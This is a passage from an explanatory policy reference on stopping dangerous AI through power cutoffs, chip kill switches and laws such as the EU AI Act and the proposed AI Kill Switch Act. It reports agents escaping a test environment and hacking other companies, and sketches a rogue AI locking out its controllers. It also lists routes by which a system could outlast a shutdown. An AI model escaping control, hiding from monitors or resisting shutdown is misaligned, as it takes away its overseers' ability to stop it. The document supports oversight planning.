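| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system has access to computers abroad |

The fifth step is difficult because the redundant connections that protect a service from accidental outages also make it harder to shut off on purpose. If ten companies each provide a connection, and each independently has a 95% chance of cutting it in time, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

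The report identifies five ways an order to cut power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the right building, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The legal problem is mostly that the rules for the grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains in a summary of the report. The drafters of those rules also didn't imagine a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, and Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if private firms don't act voluntarily.

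A court can stop the computers sooner by ordering the operator to shut the site down than by ordering the utility to disconnect it. Suppose an order takes 24 hours to obtain and the site has 12 hours of generator fuel. The operator can shut the computers down after 24 hours, but disconnecting the site would stop them after 36 hours at the earliest, and later if more fuel arrives. An order to the utility therefore makes sense mainly when the operator can't or won't comply, and it should cover fuel deliveries too.

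Finding the right party can be difficult in a shared building. NERC's guide distinguishes sites that rent out servers from sites where customers bring their own, and sometimes their own batteries. At the second kind, the building's owner controls the space, cooling and incoming power, but only the customer controls the servers. The owner might have to cut power to a whole room to stop one customer's machine.

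Shutting down a data centre is still not hard if its operator cooperates. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. Many computer rooms also have an emergency button that cuts off both grid and battery power, mainly to protect firefighters. Owners tend to dislike these buttons because people have pressed them by accident. Vermeer is concerned that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, because a shutdown costs them money and may help their competitors.

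The report therefore shows only that the government has no fast, lawful way to stop a rogue system through the electricity supply if the companies involved fail to act. This finding is narrower than the title suggests, since it leaves open whether the system could be stopped in some other way. The gap is still serious, because people usually think of cutting the power as the last resort. It is wider for AI in everyday use than for AI in training. Serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could do it are smaller, more numerous and harder to identify, and they are more likely to have batteries.

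### Precise stops and certain stops

A less drastic stop is often available. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could intervene, from hardware and buildings to software and networks. Each level has an "intervention owner" who has the technical ability to carry out the stop and may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner.

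Every level also offers narrow and broad options. On a network, an engineer could block one address or cut off many, and in a data centre, the operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Four common targets compare like this:

| Target | Who can usually stop it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| One account | The company running the model | That customer's other work |
| One model | The developer, plus any other company that hosts it | Every customer's work with that model |
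| One chip or server | Whoever controls the machine | Other jobs on it |
| One site | The data-centre operator | Every service in the building |

The less investigators know about an AI system, the more they generally have to shut down to stop it. If a criminal is misusing an ordinary commercial model, blocking the account is enough. Blocking an account achieves little if investigators have the wrong one or the system has several. To shut down the whole data centre, they need to know only where the system runs, but doing so may also cut off a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

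Suppose they have traced a dangerous system to one building, and that it will do *H* units of harm if it keeps running. A stop that does *D* units of harm to other users and works with probability *q* has an expected total harm of *D* + (1 − *q*)*H*. With invented figures for three of the stops:

| Stop | *D* | *q* | Total if *H* = 10 | Total if *H* = 100 | Total if *H* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
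| Account | 0.1 | 50% | 5.1 | 50.1 | 250.1 |
| Model | 5 | 80% | 7 | 25 | 105 |
| Site | 30 | 95% | 30.5 | 35 | 55 |

The account is the best target for a small danger, the model for a medium one and the site for a large one. But the operators don't have to choose only one. At *H* = 100, they could block the account, check whether that worked, and move on to the model and then the site only if necessary. If each broader stop would catch everything a narrower one would, the expected total is

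0.1 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.05 × 100 = 13.6

That is little more than half the 25 units for the best single stop, but it leaves out the harm done while the operators check. They have to check after a failed stop 0.7 times on average, so escalating is still better if each delay does less than about 16 units of harm. For a fast-moving attack, they should start with a broader stop.

Escalating step by step only works if someone can tell whether a stop succeeded. Feldgoise and colleagues say officials need to know this when they issue an order, along with where the incident originates, the least disruptive stop that would end it, and who can carry it out. An official who has to look for a phone number during the incident has probably lost the chance to escalate gradually.

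### Preparing the stop in advance

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four role-playing exercises that RAND ran to test how officials might cope. Participants played the president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

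In every exercise, participants wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but they didn't know whether the government could do that. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, a plan for unplugging it without endangering the public, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care. They concluded that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write such a plan. Each exercise lasted two hours, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the results show what participants felt they lacked, not whether a real shutdown would fail.

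In an earlier RAND report, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, a developer, a cloud provider and a ministry could spend the first day arguing about whether there is an emergency, which would delay any shutdown. Colgan and colleagues list slow agreement as one reason the earlier steps might fail. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write procedures for escalating an incident and practise them regularly.

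*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes building the means to halt AI into the infrastructure. Governments would decide which data centres to monitor and which measurable AI abilities, such as replicating without human help, should trigger a response. Controls at those sites could include kill switches in the chips and limits on the connections between chips.

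Companies are working on faster stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that it now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic stop doesn't have to wait for a meeting or a court. But it will sometimes stop work when nothing is wrong, as a plant's safety system does, so it suits a single agent or server much better than a data centre running other people's services.

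### Switches built into chips

Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be made to stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. A train's brake pipe works the same way, in that losing the signal stops the train. Batteries and generators wouldn't keep the chips running, and nobody would have to find the building.

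The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, has suggested a slower version, in which data centres would periodically renew a licence to keep their chips unlocked. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) describes this proposal and opposes such switches.

The time between renewals is hard to choose. If each renewal keeps a chip running for a time *T*, a halt can take up to *T* to work, and the chips will stop if they lose contact with the licensing service for longer than *T*. With *T* = 1 minute, the halt is fast, but a two-minute fault at the licensing service would stop every chip that relies on it, perhaps in thousands of hospitals and banks at once. With *T* = 30 days, such a fault would hardly matter, but a dangerous system could keep running for a month. Using a shorter *T* only at the few sites that run the most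 capable models would limit the damage from a fault, provided those sites don't also run critical services.

A bigger objection than faults is that an attacker could take control of a remote switch in every chip and use it to cut off computing, which could do more damage than most rogue AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes that its headline claim about the switches proposed in Congress. Governments have also begun to treat AI computing as something to defend. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute "a national security priority", because federal agencies are building AI into defence and infrastructure.

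The lawful holder of the switch could misuse it too. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, argues that letting the US government track chips and disable them remotely would transfer enormous power to one country, and doubts that the rest of the world would accept it. A European hospital whose AI ran on such chips would depend on the US government choosing not to disable them. Some participants in the RAND exercises also worried about how shutdown switches in networked products would affect security and civil rights.

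Supporters reply that a hardware control doesn't have to be a back door. CNAS (2024) distinguishes the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to read private data, from a security module that allows only legitimate software to run on a device. It recommends funding research on secure designs first. Better engineering would make the switch harder to steal, but it doesn't address Kellerman's concern about the government that is supposed to have it.

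Dividing the authority would help more with that, because no single government could impose a halt that needed keys from several countries. However, keyholders who disagreed could block an urgently needed halt. A keep-alive signal would have to work the opposite way from Nitzberg's, with chips continuing by default unless enough keyholders withheld their messages. Otherwise any one keyholder could stop the chips by not sending its message.

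The other option is a switch that works only from inside the building. An attacker would have to get past the guards at each site to abuse it, so a stolen key could not stop a thousand data centres at once. The switch would need to cut off the batteries and generators as well as the grid, and staff would have to test it on one section of the site at a time. But it relies on an operator who is willing to use it or to let an official in, and the Brown report's fourth step can fail without such an operator.

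## Laws and bills that require an AI off switch

If a government can't reliably stop an AI by cutting the power, it can pass a law requiring a better off switch in advance. Several legislatures have tried this since 2024. Some of the laws and bills only require a way to stop the AI, while others also let officials order its use. They vary most in how they treat a hospital or water company that depends on the AI when officials order it stopped.

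### A stop button and a backup in one product

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed technical rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Two neighbouring articles seem to pull in opposite directions:

- Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, which brings it "to a halt in a safe state".
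- Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It suggests redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". The system must also resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter its use or performance.

On a close reading, Articles 14 and 15 mostly do not conflict. Article 14 is about stopping the AI, which need not stop the service it runs. Article 15 requires the AI to resist *unauthorised* people, and the operator's own staff are authorised.

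Suppose an AI controls the pumps in a city's water network. One design could satisfy both articles:

1. Two servers run the AI, and the second takes over if the first one fails.
2. The stop button sends its order to both servers, so the second doesn't mistake the halt for a crash.
3. A conventional controller then runs the pumps within fixed pressure limits.
4. The button works only in the control room, for staff with a key.

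The conventional controller is the backup when the AI breaks, and it also makes it safe to stop the AI with the button. Demand for water changes by the hour, so a cheaper design that cut the AI's power and left the pumps at their last setting would hardly be safe.

The Act leaves room for weaker designs. It requires oversight measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the company that builds the system can leave some of them to the organisation that uses it. If the manual leaves the fallback to a water company and the company never provides one, the stop button will work, but pressing it may cut off the water supply. NIS2, a separate EU directive on cybersecurity, requires operators of essential services to plan for continuity, but it doesn't set a minimum level of service for when their AI is off.

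Another article of the AI Act requires an organisation to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health or safety. It must also tell the supplier and the authorities. The article has no exception for a service that would fail without the AI, so a water company without a fallback would have to choose between breaking the Act and cutting off its customers.

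Authorities can order a high-risk system off the market or out of service by a deadline they set, up to 15 working days away. That is usually enough time for a planned handover, but building a fallback from scratch takes longer.

### Which AI the EU rules cover, and when

The Act may not cover the grid AI described at the start of this reference. It applies to *safety components* of critical infrastructure, which its preamble describes as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". The preamble's examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An AI that balances the grid is necessary for the grid to function, so on this wording it isn't a safety component.

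The Act's own definition is wider and also includes any component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, which describes the grid AI well. The definition carries more legal weight than the preamble, but a company that wanted to avoid the rules could still rely on the preamble. That narrower reading would have the odd result of requiring a stop button for a pressure monitor but not for the AI running the whole network.

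These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Systems put on the market before then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Much of the AI that utilities install in the meantime could therefore run for years without being legally required to have a stop button.

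### California's vetoed clause and Montana's law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required them to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy under their control. They also had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would do so.

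The bill required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The duty was weak, and it fell on a company that might not know which of its customers ran hospitals. But it applied at the moment of the shutdown, when the disruption would happen.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. This is a fair criticism of a law on critical services, since the bill would have covered a huge model that mostly wrote marketing copy but not a small one running a water plant. The EU's approach of sorting systems by use handles this better, but a size threshold is better at catching general-purpose models that might do harm far from where anyone deployed them.

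A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to build an off switch. On September 18, 2026, he issued an executive order to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". Feldgoise and colleagues list the order alongside bills from both parties in Congress. A governor can order state agencies to work on a switch, but imposing a duty like SB 1047's on private developers would normally require a new law.

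Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 instead limits the state's power to restrict people's lawful use of computers. Any restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is a hard test to pass in court. A state official who wanted to halt an AI would have to meet that test.

The same law covers critical infrastructure that an AI controls wholly or partly. The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy based on recognised standards, but may do so after the AI is running. The original bill was stricter and would have required operators to be able to return control to people within a reasonable time, and to maintain and test a fallback for running the facility without the AI. That draft came closer than any other text here to requiring what a critical service needs, and it put the duty on the operator, who is best placed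 to carry it out.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed American text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. An OpenAI model had just broken out of its test environment and hacked another AI company, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

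The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for example over the internet, and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not cover a utility that trained an AI for its own grid. A lawyer quoted by TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill to major developers and system builders.

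CISA would write the detailed rules within 90 days. They would require each company to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The text doesn't require companies to practise any of this. It also doesn't exempt copies on a customer's own servers, such as the static models on the Pentagon's systems, which Anthropic can't reach. CISA could exclude these copies when it defines which systems the law covers. If it didn't, a supplier might have to build the remote switch that the Pentagon feared.

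### When the government could order a stop

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- The AI does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
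- The AI conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

Some of these conditions are much easier to meet than others. The second requires a disaster, but a coding agent could arguably meet the fourth by changing a safety setting without permission, even if the change did no damage. Low thresholds are reasonable because an AI that hides from its monitors is a warning sign, and officials shouldn't have to wait for deaths before acting. But they also mean that the list does little to limit the government's power, so the main limit is the requirement that an order be proportionate.

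Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI hack and the Commerce Department order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The bill doesn't match either event well. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI described the hack as part of an internal evaluation. CISA could reply that breaking into another company's computers is not testing. That is probably the better reading, but the question should be settled before an attack is under way.

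The June case is harder to fit under the bill. Officials feared what people might do with a jailbreak, but the model hadn't hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or caused any deaths. Unless officials stretched the definition of an unintended goal, the bill would have given them no power to act, and they would have had to use export controls again.

Under the bill, a credible risk is enough to trigger the measures that CISA might require of companies, but the government can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. This is narrower than the description given by one supporter, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said the bill would let the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

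### Who has to consider the disruption

The texts assign the job of thinking about critical services to different people at different times:

| Text | Status | Who considers the disruption | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with the high-risk rules postponed | The system's designer | Before the sale |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer | At the shutdown |
| Montana's law | In force | The operator, in a general risk policy | After the AI is running |
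| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | CISA | When it writes the rules |

The House bill would require CISA to consider requiring graduated measures, from slowing a model down to shutting it off. One of these is moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. CISA would also have to consider the risk that such measures "could disrupt critical infrastructure".

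The transfer to a backup is the bill's most useful idea for critical services, and no other text in the table has an equivalent for developers. But a developer can carry out only part of that transfer. It can keep an older model running for its customers, as happened with Opus 4.8 in June, though the older model may share the fault. If a hospital never bought a conventional controller for its power supply, the developer can't switch the hospital to one, and the bill puts no duty on the hospital.

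CISA also has to *consider* these things only while writing its rules. The section on emergency orders doesn't mention critical infrastructure. It requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which ties the response to the danger, the left side of the halting rule *pH* > *D*. It leaves out *D*, the harm from losing the service.

A sensible secretary would consider *D* anyway, and a court might decide that a proportionate order has to take it into account. But the secretary could also comply with the text by shutting down a model at once because the incident was grave and immediate, without asking who was using it. The company would have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them "as soon as practicable", but the bill doesn't require it to do so before the shutdown.

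One argument for leaving *D* out is that assessing the effect on thousands of customers would take time in an emergency, and a company that wanted to delay could claim that the government had done the assessment badly. A short exception might avoid most of this. Suppose a faulty model does 0.01 units of harm a day at each of its 10,000 customers, or 100 units a day in total. Twenty of the customers are hospitals without a ready fallback, and an abrupt stop would do 2 units of harm at each. If the order gives the hospitals one more day to change over, the fault does another 0.2 units of harm there, but the hospitals avoid 40.

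The exception works in this example because the harm is spread evenly among the customers. If the model's copies were working together to escape control, twenty copies left running might still be dangerous enough that the hospitals would have to be cut off with everyone else. The order could leave that decision to the secretary, but only if someone had already listed the twenty hospitals, and the bill doesn't require anyone to keep such a list.

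### Appeals, fines and the length of an order

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force during this time, so a mistaken stop could last a week before the company got a reply. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

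Only the company that received the order can appeal. A hospital that lost its AI would have no right under the bill to ask for an exception, although it might know far more about the damage than the developer does. The secretary has to report each order to Congress, with the reasons and the action taken, but the report doesn't have to cover how the halt affected users.

An order under the House bill has no expiry date either. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, so ministers have to make the case for them again. A similar limit in the House bill would prevent the government from leaving a model switched off just because nobody had reviewed the order.

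Companies that don't maintain the required switches could pay up to $2 million a day, and those that disobey an emergency order up to $20 million a day. $20 million is about two weeks' AI revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, but less than four hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion a year. A company of that size could treat the fine as a cost of staying online, so the government's power to seek a court order might matter more.

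The bill fines a company for failing to stop but provides no compensation if the government stops it by mistake. When in doubt, both the company and the official are therefore safer shutting down, at least on paper. That bias is right for a model nobody depends on, but not for one that keeps a water supply running.

### Where the other proposals stand

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the developer, rather than the government, decide whether to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, has introduced another kill switch bill in the House.

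On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause more delay.

Paul also asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That case is fairly easy, because a pharmacist can check prescriptions without the software, and turning it off is usually safe. He objected more broadly that an open-ended mandate could affect AI throughout the economy. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that he thought it "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day. The thresholds in the House bill partly address that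 objection, but they leave out smaller systems in dangerous places.

The prospects for passing a bill were poor even before the vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance of action before the November elections as essentially gone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to move, although the heads of several AI companies had just called for the industry to slow down. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" for action among Senate Republicans. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

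The British government turned down an amendment that would have given it last-resort powers over dangerous AI. It does have general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, ministers can make temporary regulations that ban specified activities, and Parliament must approve them within seven days. The act was written for emergencies such as floods and attacks, and nobody has tested it against an AI company.

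But it gives more weight to continuity than most of the AI laws and bills do. The purposes it lists for emergency regulations include protecting or restoring health services and supplies of water, energy and food. In principle, ministers could use one set of regulations both to halt an AI and to keep the services that relied on it running. A dedicated power would still be faster and clearer, because officials wouldn't have to work out during the emergency whether an old law let them halt an AI.

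### Who should be able to order a stop

Supporters of letting the government order a shutdown argue first that companies can't be left to decide alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no US law guarantees a developer can shut down its own model. Much of the harm from leaving a dangerous model on also falls on people other than its developer. Kennedy's bill would require an off switch but leave the decision to use it with the company that has the most to lose from a shutdown.

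Another argument is that the government already stops models, but without suitable rules. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the June directive exposed enormous federal power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for when to use it. The House bill would at least require a finding, a report to Congress and a route to court, so someone who distrusts the government might prefer it to the present situation. However, the bill leaves the export-control power in place, so officials who found the new rules inconvenient could keep using that power instead.

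Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which also backs the bill, expects developers who can reliably shut down their agents to win customers in higher-stakes markets. He compares this ability to a car's brakes, which let it go faster. His prediction is plausible when the customer controls the off switch. But the Pentagon, one of the highest-stakes customers, tried to exclude Anthropic partly because it thought the company might be able to shut down its AI.

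Critics worry most about abuse. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline that the House bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an overstatement, since the secretary would have to identify an incident and consult two other officials. But both officials belong to the same administration, the loss-of-control category is broad, and the first appeal goes back to the person who gave the order. A government that wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident. This worry is more than theoretical, because the California court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

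Officials can also make honest mistakes. A judge could catch some of them before an order took effect, but review takes time. Suppose that half of all orders are mistaken and that each mistaken stop does 40 units of harm. A judge would block four out of five mistaken orders and none of the others, but would take 12 hours. Reviewing every order first then saves an average of

0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16 units of harm per order

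In the other half of cases, the danger is real and continues for 12 hours. Prior review is therefore worth having only if a real danger causes less than about 2.7 units of harm an hour. A model that gives bad medical advice might cause less than that, but one attacking power companies would cause far more.

A fast review after the stop avoids delaying it, and works well when the harm from a mistaken stop builds up slowly, as it does for programmers who have to use an older model. Such a review doesn't help a hospital that loses power in the first hour. Customers like that need protection in place before the order, through a fallback or a short handover that the order allows for.

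A faster order is useful only if somebody can carry it out. The Washington Examiner describes a scenario in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. A switch that ran through those servers would then be useless, and according to the Brown report, it is doubtful that the government could quickly enforce an order through the electricity supply. CISA's rules would therefore have to require a switch that works without the AI's cooperation. The bill's text requires only "a technical capability", and the voluntary standards on how to shut a system down could appear 90 days after the binding rules.

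In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) complain that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The House bill specifies the first two in some detail, but its only standard for the third is "proportionate".

The customer could hold a switch too. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, Axios reported. It blocks the credentials the agent needs. A water company with a switch like this can stop the AI in its own plant when its staff are ready to take over, and a mistake affects only that plant. But the water company can't stop the same model anywhere else, and it may not know the model is dangerous until the developer or the government warns it.

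A workable law could assign the power to stop an AI according to how widely the stop would apply. An operator could halt the AI in its own facility at any time, and would have to keep a tested fallback, as Montana's first draft proposed. A developer could suspend an account or withdraw a faulty version, giving critical customers notice when there was time. Only the government could order a model shut down everywhere, for a limited period, and a court would review the order within a day or two. The main cost would be fallbacks that operators have to pay for but might never use, and small water companies would probably need public money for them.
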